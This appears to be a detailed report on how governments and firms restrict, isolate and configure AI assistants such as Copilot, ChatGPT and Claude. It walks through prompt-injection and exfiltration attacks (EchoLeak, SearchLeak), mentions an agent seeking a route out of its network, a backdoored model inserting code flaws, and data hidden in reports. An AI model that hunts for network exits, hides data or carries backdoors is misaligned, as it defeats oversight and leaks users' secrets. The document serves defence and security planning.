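Sweden's Government Offices, made up of the prime minister's office and the ministries, did nearly the opposite. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) reported that on October 26, 2026 they blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers and kept Microsoft Copilot. Staff who try to open either chatbot are redirected to Copilot. Il Post's *Il governo svedese ha bloccato l'accesso ad alcuni servizi di intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that staff had been using AI services whose suppliers had no agreement with the government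 on protecting information. The government approved Copilot after a risk assessment and added further safeguards, which it did not describe, citing security.

Despite the block, some staff can still reach ChatGPT and Claude through a platform that the Government Offices developed, according to a report by the news agency TT carried in Dagens PS, *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026). The tax agency and the agency that runs compulsory care homes have also blocked such services, and the debt enforcement agency is considering it.

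The Swedish decision therefore concerns contracts and control over how the models are reached, and the same models remain available through an approved route. That addresses leaks by well-meaning staff to personal accounts, which appear to have been the actual problem, but it does much less to prevent hijacking. The assistant that is still allowed has the closest connection to mail and files, and EchoLeak worked against a version of Copilot that customers used under contract. A ministry worried mainly about hostile emails would have had more reason to restrict Copilot's access to the mailbox than to block a web page.

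In 2025 the University of Pennsylvania's information security office advised against using Recall, judging that it created unacceptable security, legal and privacy problems. A university can remove Recall from the PCs it manages, but researchers and students often work on computers they bought themselves. A doctoral student's own Copilot+ PC could save snapshots of a colleague's unpublished data, or of patient records open in a web portal. For sensitive projects, the laboratory can allow access to the data only from managed computers, which is easier to enforce than a rule about everyone's laptop.

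China's restrictions on OpenClaw are an example of controlling an assistant that has no supplier to negotiate with. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that users install on a computer and direct through messaging apps. It can read files, run commands and use the accounts the user connects, and it became popular in China within weeks of drawing worldwide attention in January 2026. In March, Bloomberg reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install it on office devices. Some had to report existing installations so that security staff could check and possibly remove them.

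At about the same time, local authorities such as those in Shenzhen's Longgang district were offering support to businesses that built on OpenClaw. The two policies are compatible, since the central notices concerned office computers at sensitive organisations and the local schemes aimed to develop an industry. But an employee might easily have taken the local support as permission to use OpenClaw at work. A site that bans an agent should also block its installation, because blocking one company's website will not stop employees from getting open-source software elsewhere.

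### Whether a ban reduces the harm

The best argument for keeping devices out is that the site doesn't have to trust the supplier's privacy notice, understand its encryption design or wait for a patch. The ReLeak attacks showed that a safeguard described in a supplier's documentation can fail, but keeping phones out of the room protects it from such flaws, even undiscovered ones. Guards can also enforce the rule without knowing anything about AI, and the site doesn't need to make a new decision each time a feature is added.

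Switching assistant features off protects less than keeping devices out, because the administrator still depends on the supplier to make the switch work and to keep it doing the same thing after an update. Removing the software or the microphone reduces that dependence. Because a software setting on a personal phone depends on the supplier in this way, a classified site should not accept it as a substitute for leaving the phone in a locker.

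The main argument against bans is that people get round them. Many of the figures on staff use of unapproved AI tools, known as shadow AI, come from companies that sell products to detect it. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) is a better source. The University of Melbourne led the study, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, with KPMG, a consultancy that also sells advice on AI. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules, including by putting company information into public tools, and more than half had hidden their use.

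The survey shows that breaking the rules is common, but not that bans cause it. It covered ordinary workplaces, where the penalty is usually mild, and people may understate their own misconduct. An audit at Sweden's transport agency, which did not rely on self-reports, found that staff had entered sensitive information into ten different AI tools, according to Dolejš in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*. This supports blocking unapproved tools, but also suggests that blocking only the two best-known ones may move the problem to the others.

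The US Secret Service shows how a restriction can push staff towards a less safe device, although the case does not involve AI. In June 2026, an inspector general found a culture of using personal devices, even in protective operations, according to FedScoop (2026). Government phones lacked messaging apps that foreign partners used, and they blocked some websites. ClearanceJobs reported that staff who had to research a restaurant before an official's visit used their own phones. The website filter probably protected the government phone, but the search then put the official's plans on a device that the agency did not control. Since officers with clearances did this for a routine task, office staff will probably do the same when they need a translation.

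Bans also slow work. In May 2018, the Associated Press described Pentagon staff huddling near doorways and in the courtyard, where phones were allowed and had a signal, to make calls and read email. An engineer at a site that bans assistants may spend an afternoon on a summary that a competitor's engineer gets from an assistant in a minute.

Whether a partial ban is worthwhile depends on how many leaks it prevents and where the remaining ones go. In the earlier example, questions from 500 employees to an assistant caused a leak every two working days. If a ban stops 90% of the questions and staff ask the rest through personal accounts, the same rate produces a leak every 20 working days. However, each leak now goes to a supplier that has no contract with the site and whose terms may allow human reviewers to read the leaked material, and the site's logs may not show the leak.

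The ban reduces total harm if a leak to a personal account is less than ten times as bad as a leak to the contracted supplier. With classified information, the two leaks are about equally serious because neither supplier's system has approval to hold it, so the ban clearly reduces harm. With a bid price or a draft report, the contracted supplier may delete the text and never use it, so a leak to a personal account could well be more than ten times as bad. The threshold of ten assumes that a ban stops 90% of questions. If it stops only half, the ban helps only when a leak to a personal account is less than twice as bad.

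Giving staff an approved alternative improves these numbers because they have less reason to use a personal account. Sweden provided one on the day of its block, whereas Samsung only promised one when it imposed its 2023 ban.

### The US House's ban on Copilot

The US House of Representatives restricted ChatGPT in June 2023, allowing limited use of the paid version and banning the free one. In March 2024 its chief administrative officer, Catherine Szpindor, declared Microsoft Copilot "unauthorized for House use". In her guidance, she cited the risk of leaking House data to cloud services the House had not approved, and announced that her office would remove Copilot from all House Windows devices and block it, according to Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024).

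The ban applied only to the commercial version. Five days later Szpindor told staff that her office planned to review a government version with stricter security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). The House announced Copilot's return on September 17, 2025, almost 18 months after the ban. Up to 6,000 staff could have licences for a year, with what the House called "heightened legal and data protections", and the assistant could connect to their email and stored files (Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025)).

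As its supporters would want, the ban let the House study Copilot without relying on Microsoft's assurances, and change its mind once a suitable version and terms were available. FedScoop described a wider review, lasting more than two years, in which a working group tested ChatGPT with dozens of House offices, and officials reviewed other tools, including Gemini and Apple Intelligence.

Critics of the House's review process can point to its delays. Aubrey Wilson, a former House official at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, testified in March 2026 that approvals taking more than a year were not uncommon and that some requests got no formal answer. Wilson argued in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that such delays did not make the House more secure. The House put low-risk and high-risk tools through the same review,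 so a minor update to an approved product could wait behind a new one that needed access to constituents' data. Wilson also reported that staff at every training session she had led on Capitol Hill said they were unsure what the rules allowed. She was asking for funding for faster reviews and more training, and her foundation promotes the use of AI in legislatures, but uncertainty about the rules is still a plausible cause of unapproved use.

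Nobody has published figures on how many House staff used Copilot or other assistants on personal devices during the ban, or on leaks before and after it, so it is unclear whether the ban reduced harm. Staff could still make limited use of the paid version of ChatGPT, which may have made them less likely to break the rules.

Use grew quickly after the House reversed the ban. By December 17, 2025, 150 members' offices had licences, and every office was due to have access in January, subcommittee chairwoman Stephanie Bice said at a hearing published as the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). In June 2026 the House gave all staff a separate secure chatbot. The following month, Bice asked for funding for an agent connected to data sources throughout the House, according to the committee's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House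 AI Agent* (2026).

The House gave staff access to Copilot before some of the protective measures were ready. The Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) shows that in the first half of 2026 the House was still preparing to test sensitivity labels, the marks on files that can keep an assistant away from protected documents. By then staff had been able to connect Copilot to their mail and files for months. The House had spent a year and a half deciding whether to trust the supplier, and could have used some of that time to label its own documents. A site that imposes a temporary ban can avoid this by writing down which tests, contract terms and internal changes would end the ban, who is responsible for each, and when that person must report.

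## Running an assistant on an isolated network

A ban leaves people who work with classified information without an assistant. An isolated network can give them one without sending their questions outside the network. But suppliers call very different arrangements "secure" or "private", and only some of these are cut off from the internet.

### Four degrees of isolation

The table compares typical arrangements. Contracts differ, so a site should ask its own supplier for the answers in each column.

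| Arrangement | Who can see prompts | How updates arrive | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's ordinary cloud, under a business contract | The supplier's systems, and its staff where the contract allows | The supplier changes the model when it chooses | The supplier and the customer |
| Cloud region for government customers | The same, but the staff must usually meet citizenship or screening rules | The supplier installs them after government approval | The supplier and the customer |
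| Classified cloud | Cleared staff of the government agency and the supplier | Cleared staff move approved files across the boundary | The agency, often with cleared supplier staff |
| Model on the site's own machines behind an air gap | The site's administrators | The site imports them by controlled transfer | The site alone |

Users reach a government cloud region over networks that connect to the internet, so it is not isolated, even though it has its own data centres and screened staff. The Pentagon's impact levels for cloud systems help distinguish such regions from isolated networks. Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified data, and level 6 covers information up to secret. Level 7 is "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A supplier's level 5 approval therefore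 does not make its assistant suitable for a classified room.

A site that runs its own model also takes over the supplier's work, including watching for misuse, because nobody outside can read the prompts. The administrators can read every question that staff ask, so they need clearance for all the material those questions cover. The site can send a copy of the logs to a separate security team, so that an administrator who misuses the system cannot erase the evidence.

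An air gap doesn't switch off AI features that run on the PC itself, so administrators should remove Recall from isolated computers too.

### What the Pentagon and the national laboratories have deployed

The Pentagon's largest AI service, GenAI.mil, is for unclassified work. The War Department (2025) launched it on December 9, 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026, also at level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

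The published figures on GenAI.mil's growth measure different things. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, describes the June total of 1.5 million as daily users. But the Department of War (2026) put the number of people who had ever used the service in its first six months at just over 1.6 million. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone who had tried it used it every day, so the 1.5 million was probably also a running total. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a better measure of regular use in September. That weekly count is about two thirds of the roughly 3 million people with access.

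New models can take a long time to reach a government service. On February 9, OpenAI announced that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, the company expected to start in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). After months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026), ChatGPT arrived 203 days after the announcement.

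GenAI.mil also does less than an operating-system-level assistant. An anonymous US official complained that it could not work inside an email inbox and that other software could not use it (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official also could not build agents with it, although the department counts hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform. The department may be counting simple tools that users set up for repeated tasks.

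Keeping the model out of the inbox improves security, because an outsider's email can reach the model only if an employee copies it in. But it also makes outside tools more attractive. The same official pays for Claude at home and claimed to finish in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official did not mention using government data at home, but such a large difference would tempt some people to do so.

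On May 1, 2026 the War Department announced agreements to put AI on its level 6 and level 7 networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalising the details and that the department did not disclose start dates or payments. The announcement is therefore evidence of what was permitted and planned more than of what was already running.

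By September, models from at least two of the companies were in use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that military users of Maven, Palantir's data-analysis system, were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok, which now belongs to SpaceX. There is less public evidence about the other six companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the computers that models run on, so a site should ask which models it can use on them.

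The department also wants GenAI.mil to run at levels 6 and 7. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in its AI office, described the plan in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. When ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform in August, the department announced them only for level 5.

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have gone further towards running a model on their own machines. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network that year so that scientists at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories could also use the model. OpenAI does not give ordinary customers copies of its leading models, so a firm without a weapons laboratory's bargaining power will usually have to choose a model that anyone can download.

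### What isolation stops

On a network with no route out, prompts and documents cannot reach the supplier, so it cannot keep conversations, show them to human reviewers or train a model on them, even if its terms allow it to.

An isolated network also prevents an outsider from controlling the assistant over the internet and collecting the results. On such a network, EchoLeak's request for an image from an outside server would have failed, and the stolen information would have stayed inside. The coding agent on the Pentagon's NIPRNet could send out passwords because that network connects to the internet.

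These benefits depend on how the site separates the network from the internet. With a firewall, one wrong setting can open a path, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tests showed that an agent may look for such a path. An air-gapped network has no cable or wireless link to the internet to misconfigure, so staff bring files in on a disk or through a data diode, a device whose hardware passes data in only one direction.

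Information can still leave through the approved route. A hijacked assistant could hide a password in white text in a report, which an employee could then export without noticing the password. Reviewers can reduce this risk by converting files to plain text and reading them before release. This check is unreliable if the assistant conceals the information in ordinary wording, so reviewers should be most careful with documents that the assistant wrote.

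### What isolation does not stop

**Hostile text in imported documents.** An isolated model can still follow instructions hidden in a document, though this form of prompt injection is slower because someone must first import the document. Intelligence staff are especially exposed because they import material written by adversaries, who may expect them to do so. The attacker cannot easily receive stolen files but can try to distort a summary, hide a warning or, if the assistant can take actions, delete or alter records.

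A site can limit the damage by giving the model read-only access until tests justify more. US Army Cyber Command is developing agents to defend the Army's networks. They work first in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and humans check their work as they move onto the real network (Lawrence, 2026, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said that none had strayed so far, but this is the command's own assessment of a programme that began in April.

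An air gap does not stop authorised users from misusing the assistant. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks in 2009 and 2010 without an AI assistant. An assistant could help such a person find the most damaging documents in minutes. It could also help investigators if they review its logs, which record what the person asked for, whereas browsing folders may reveal much less about a person's purpose.

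**Answers that cross need-to-know boundaries.** Under the need-to-know rule, people may see classified information only if they have the right clearance and need the information for their work. An assistant can break this rule in several ways, even if no data leaves the network.

The simplest problem is a permission error, such as an engineer's account that mistakenly has access to another project's folder. The fix is to correct the permissions before turning on the assistant.

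Leaks between projects are harder to correct when they come from training. If a firm trains a model further on documents from projects A and B, the model's parameters, the numbers it learned, reflect both sets. If staff from both projects then use the model, an answer to someone from project A may include facts from project B, and the software has no file to check permissions on. It is safer not to train the model on restricted material and to have ordinary software fetch only the files that the person asking may open.

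An assistant can also combine facts from documents that the person is entitled to read. Someone who reads 20 documents a day would need 100 working days to get through a shared library of 2,000, and would forget much of it. An assistant can search all of them to answer one question and give a test's location, date and purpose together. Permission checks don't prevent this, because the person is allowed to open each document. A site can reduce the risk by splitting the library by project and having a security officer ask the assistant questions whose answers would be classified at a higher level than any one document.

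If the assistant saves memories from one session and uses them in another, an employee who works on two projects can unintentionally carry facts between them. The site should give each project its own conversation history or turn memory off.

All of this depends on accurate markings. The Pentagon began a pilot programme in October that uses AI to manage classification and the handling of sensitive information. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence and Vincent, 2026) reports that a department memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Faster marking would help a search assistant exclude the right files. But if the AI marks a document too low, every assistant that relies on the marking will repeat the error, so people need to check a sample of its decisions.

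**Flaws in the supplied model or software.** An isolated network receives security fixes late because someone has to test them and carry them in. If a site imports fixes once a month, a fix waits about 15 days on average even before testing. This delay has become more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which an AI model, GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. An attacker still needs a way in, such as an infected document or a dishonest employee, but a removable drive can be enough, as it was for Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

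The model itself may also contain hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A site can check that its copy matches the developer's published file, but a match does not show that the file is harmless. It is more useful to treat the model as untrusted, give it few permissions and have people review any code it writes.

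### The lag of downloadable models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so a site can download the model and run it offline. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far these models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded an open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

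Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Both indexes combine many tests, so they may exaggerate what a site loses on summaries and translations, which most leading models do well. The gap probably matters more for difficult programming or finding security flaws.

An isolated site's lag can exceed these figures because it grows by one day for every day the site keeps the same model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. A site that installed it that day and kept it for a year would end the year 429 days behind (64 + 365), or about 14 months. A site that did the same with Ergo would end up 540 days behind, or about 18 months. Approval delays like the one for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil would add to both. Replacing the model every few months would limit the lag, but someone would have to test and approve each replacement.

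The best downloadable model is also Chinese, which some sites will not accept. A model on an isolated machine cannot send anything to its developer, but isolation doesn't remove any hidden flaws from the code it writes or any political slant from its answers. A university laboratory that uses the model to sort its own notes may reasonably accept that risk. The case against the model is stronger for a defence contractor, because a foreign state would want to influence its code and analysis, and its customer may refuse the model anyway.

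The strongest models also need expensive computers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, it fills 1.5 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model with 550 billion parameters, needs about 275 gigabytes at the same rate, plus working space. AWS News' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026) gives the ml.p5en.48xlarge server as an example of the hardware Nemotron requires. That server has eight high-end AI chips with about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is still too little for Kimi.

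### When a site has to give up its supplier

Pentagon staff were using Anthropic's models on classified networks when Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove the company's products from their systems. Her memo, dated March 6, 2026, was obtained by CBS News and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also required contractors to stop using the products on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical activities with no workable alternative.

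Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that the surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes and argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model shut down during an operation.

The courts have not settled the dispute over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

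The removal took longer than the planned 180 days, which ended in early September. On September 10, Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Unlike a small contractor, the department had the money and influence to bring in several replacements at once. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

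An air gap protects a site from only some of the ways it could lose its assistant. A supplier can end a licence or stop sending updates, but it cannot remotely switch off a model stored on the site's own disks. A government customer's order to remove the software also applies to isolated machines, and administrators have to carry it out by hand on each one.

A site can prepare to replace its model by choosing a second one in advance and keeping a set of real tasks with known good answers, so it can test the replacement in days. It should also store its documents and instructions separately from any supplier's software. It will often have to rebuild its search index after changing models, because different models produce incompatible vectors.

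### Whether 60 classified staff justify an isolated system

The illustrative firm already keeps outside assistants away from its classified room, so an isolated model would not make the room safer and would introduce some of the risks described above. The reasons to install one are that it would save time and make staff less tempted to describe their work to an assistant at home.

Before buying anything, the firm should ask its government customer whether the 60 staff can use an assistant on a classified cloud that the government already runs. That would probably be cheaper, and the government would handle the updates. If the answer is no, the firm can compare a small system with a large one.

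The small system is a $50,000 server with two AI chips, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. It could run a model such as OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b, whose roughly 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes at half a byte each. AInauten's *Accelerate Generative AI Inference on Amazon SageMaker AI with G7e Instances* also lists that model as fitting on a single server with such chips. The large system is a $400,000 server with eight chips that are more powerful, enough to run Nemotron 3 Ultra.

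All the prices are assumptions, which a real firm should replace with quotations. The prices are for a firm that already has a classified network authorised by DCSA, its security regulator, and each server's cost is spread over four years. An hour of a cleared employee's time costs $100, a full-time cleared administrator costs $200,000 a year, and staff work 230 days a year.

| Yearly cost | Small system | Large system |
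|---|---|---|
| Server | $12,500 | $100,000 |
| Power, cooling and space | $2,500 | $30,000 |
| Administrator | $50,000 (quarter-time) | $200,000 (full-time) |
| Security assessment, testing and updates | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $90,000 | $380,000 |
| Cost for each of 60 staff | $1,500 | $6,333 |
| Time each must save per day to cover it | 4 minutes | 17 minutes |

The small system is worth trying. Staff who read long requirements and write test reports could plausibly save four minutes a day, even with a model well behind the best. If only 20 of the 60 use it, each has to save about 12 minutes, which is plausible but less certain. The large system would have to save each of the 60 people about 13 minutes a day more than the small one, or about 50 minutes a day in total per user if only 20 people use it. The firm has no evidence of such a gain, so it should not buy the large system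 yet.

People account for more of these costs than computing does. At the prices for Moonshot's own cloud service listed in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), the 60 staff could each ask 20 questions a day for a total of about $4,100 a year, assuming a typical question uses 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and its answer 500. The small isolated system costs more than 20 times as much, mainly because the firm pays for its own administrator and security work. Those costs rise slowly with the number of users, so a site with 600 cleared staff could justify a much better system. An isolated system of any size would be hard to justify for the firm's other 940 employees, who do no classified work, if a contracted cloud service can meet the rules for their information.

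The firm should run the small system for six months without letting it act in other programs, and compare how long matched tasks take with and without it. If regular users save less time than the minimum in the table, the firm should shut it down.

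## Limiting an approved assistant on an office network

Staff who do no classified work can use a commercial assistant in the supplier's cloud, provided the firm limits what it can read, where it can send data and what it can do. At the illustrative firm, the 540 people in the laboratory and on the production floor have a separate system for controlled information. The office network has the remaining 460 accounts, 400 for office staff and 60 ordinary accounts for people who also work in the classified room. Suppose all 460 get Microsoft 365 Copilot. The administrator should fix file permissions first, because most of the later controls only limit what Copilot does with files the user can already open.

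### Cleaning up file permissions

Copilot searches with the employee's own access rights, and many employees can open far more than anyone intended. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, says the usual causes are sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years.

For example, a purchasing officer might have worked at the firm for six years and changed teams twice. The numbers are illustrative, but an administrator can get the real ones from a permissions report.

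| Why the account has access | Files it can open | Files the job needs |
|---|---|---|
| The officer's own files | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Purchasing team's site | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Sites open to all staff | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Groups from two earlier jobs | 9,000 | 0 |
| Old sharing links | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 30,000 | 12,000 |

The officer does not need 18,000 of these files. If one in 100 holds something sensitive, such as a colleague's salary or a bid price, 180 of them are sensitive. Before Copilot, finding them all by opening one file a minute would have taken the officer 300 hours, or 40 working days. Copilot can search the whole collection to answer one question. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, told John that permission systems relied on this kind of friction to deter curious people, and that agents don't get frustrated or tired.

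Sites open to all staff are the best place to start. Restricting the misplaced folders there closes 8,000 files to the officer and most of the other 459 accounts. Removing the officer from the old groups closes 9,000 files, but only to the officer. Within each set of files, the firm should deal with personnel records and bids before old meeting notes. It also needs to repeat the review whenever someone changes jobs, or the officer's successor will have the same problem in six years.

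Cleaning up a large file system can take months. In the meantime, administrators can use Restricted Content Discovery, a setting that hides whole sites from Copilot. The setting does not change who can open the files, so an employee can still paste their contents into a question. People who legitimately use a hidden site also lose Copilot's help with it.

*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two thirds of organisations in a CoreView survey had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. CoreView sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from that worry. Delay is still sensible if the organisation uses the time to fix file permissions, since Copilot will otherwise expose the same files whenever it is deployed.

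### Choosing what a label does

After the clean-up, the purchasing officer can open 12,000 files, all of them needed for the job. Some of these, such as a draft contract or a supplier's secret price, may still be unsuitable for an AI system to process. Sensitivity labels mark such files, but a label reading "Highly Confidential" does not by itself keep Copilot out. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, compares four ways to give it that effect. (Purview is Microsoft's set of data-protection tools.)

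| Control | What it stops | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption that withholds the right to extract text | Copilot reading the file anywhere | People can no longer copy text from it |
| Double Key Encryption, where the customer holds one of two keys | Microsoft opening the file at all | The customer has to run a key service |
| Data loss prevention rule for Copilot | Copilot processing files with chosen labels | Needs Microsoft's more expensive licences or an add-on |
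| Label setting that blocks content analysis | Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook | Copilot in Teams and Copilot Chat can still use the file |

The label setting also turns off other features that analyse the file, including warnings that an action would break a data-protection rule. In October 2026, Windows Forum's *Purview Sensitivity Labels Now Block All Office Content Analysis Features* (2026) reported that the setting now covered all such features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and that the change applied automatically to existing labels. A firm could therefore lose those warnings without changing anything.

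The illustrative firm could reasonably encrypt a few dozen files, such as plans for an acquisition, and apply the data loss prevention rule to everything else marked confidential. Encrypting every confidential file would stop staff from copying a paragraph into an ordinary report, and they would soon look for ways around the encryption.

Labels also have to follow information into new documents. Since July 2026, a file that Copilot generates has taken the highest label found in the data it used, according to *Copilot Created the Document* (Kusenberg, 2026). This protects summaries as well as their sources. But the software copies the label regardless of what the new text contains, so a harmless page that takes one date from a highly confidential file is also labeled highly confidential. A file generated from unlabeled sources inherits no label.

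That gap matters more than any setting, because a rule based on labels doesn't cover files without them. Suppose 600 of the purchasing officer's 12,000 files ought to be confidential and staff have labelled 90% of them. Copilot can still use the other 60, even though the administrator's settings look correct. It can also use files whose labels are too low. The firm can reduce the number of unprotected files by giving whole folders a default label, so that a new contract is labelled confidential unless somebody decides otherwise.

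### Data loss prevention rules

A data loss prevention rule for Copilot keeps a file's contents out of Copilot's answers but does not move the file or stop the employee from opening it. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) explains that the employee sees a message saying organisational policy excluded some relevant content, and that since autumn 2026 administrators have been able to choose where the link in that message leads. A link to the site's own rules and an approved way of doing the task gives the employee an alternative to using a personal account.

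Bertram warns that under this rule Copilot may still cite a blocked file, and that the block does not apply to files an employee drags into a question. A filename alone can give away a secret, as in the comic video John describes, where an employee learns about a planned dismissal from a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". The firm should tell staff to keep project names, customers and decisions out of filenames.

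Another kind of rule checks what the employee types. If a question contains a recognisable type of sensitive information, such as a passport number, Copilot does not answer. Microsoft (2025) scheduled this feature for general release from late March 2026. Administrators can define their own types, which helps protect an organisation's secrets rather than a private individual's. For example, if a firm numbers all its drawings in the same format, a rule can look for that format, but it will miss a description of a drawing that leaves out the number.

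The same approach now covers Recall. Microsoft's *Endpoint DLP expands protection to Copilot PC Recall snapshots* (2026) announced rules, released in April 2026, that stop Recall from capturing files with restricted labels or recognisable sensitive information. Matching a pattern such as a drawing number can catch a file that nobody labelled. The protection is off until an administrator writes a policy, and it works only on employer-managed Copilot+ PCs with a recent enough version of the anti-malware software. An unlabelled plant diagram with no recognisable text would still end up in a snapshot, so removing Recall remains the safer choice where staff do not need it.

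Controls for agents are less developed. A planned control would keep files and emails already classified as sensitive out of Copilot Cowork's answers, even if they have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date. The firm has good reason to withhold Cowork from staff who handle bids and personnel records until it has tested that control.

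### The fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails

In early 2026 Copilot Chat summarised emails with a confidential label, although customers had correctly set up a data loss prevention rule to exclude them. The fault affected emails in the user's Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported it on January 21, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on February 3, and a fix was reaching customers by February 10, 20 days after the first reports. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (2026) reported that the repair was still incomplete in mid-February, that Britain's National Health Service had flagged the problem internally, and that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations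 it affected.

According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft said that the emails were the user's own and that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. It later said that a fix was in place worldwide. Microsoft is probably right that the bug gave no one new access to colleagues' information. But the customers' rule was meant to keep certain text away from the AI system, whoever was asking, and it failed for three weeks. Sent emails often quote the messages they answer, so other people's confidential words went into Copilot as well. If an outsider had hijacked the assistant during those weeks, as in EchoLeak, they could have reached the labelled emails.

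An administrator checking the settings would have found nothing wrong. The only way to notice the fault was to ask Copilot a question it should have refused. Tony Redmond, the main writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, ran this test after the fix, using an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Redmond also remarked that Sent Items seemed an easy folder for Microsoft to test. The firm can run the same check each month with a labelled dummy email in every mail folder and a labelled dummy file in every kind of storage.

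### Web access and outside connectors

When Copilot searches the web to answer a question, words from the question go to a search service. An employee who asks whether a named supplier can deliver a certain part by March may reveal a bid without opening a protected file. *DLP Extends Its Ability to Control Copilot Processing* describes an option, available to administrators since spring 2026, that lets Copilot answer a question but blocks the web search if the text contains a recognisable type of sensitive information. Pattern matching will not recognise the supplier question as sensitive, so the firm should turn web search off for the team that prepares bids and leave it on for most other staff.

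Stolen data can also leave through web search. In the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the information left through Microsoft's search engine, Bing (Okemwa, 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*). EchoLeak also sent data out through a Microsoft service.

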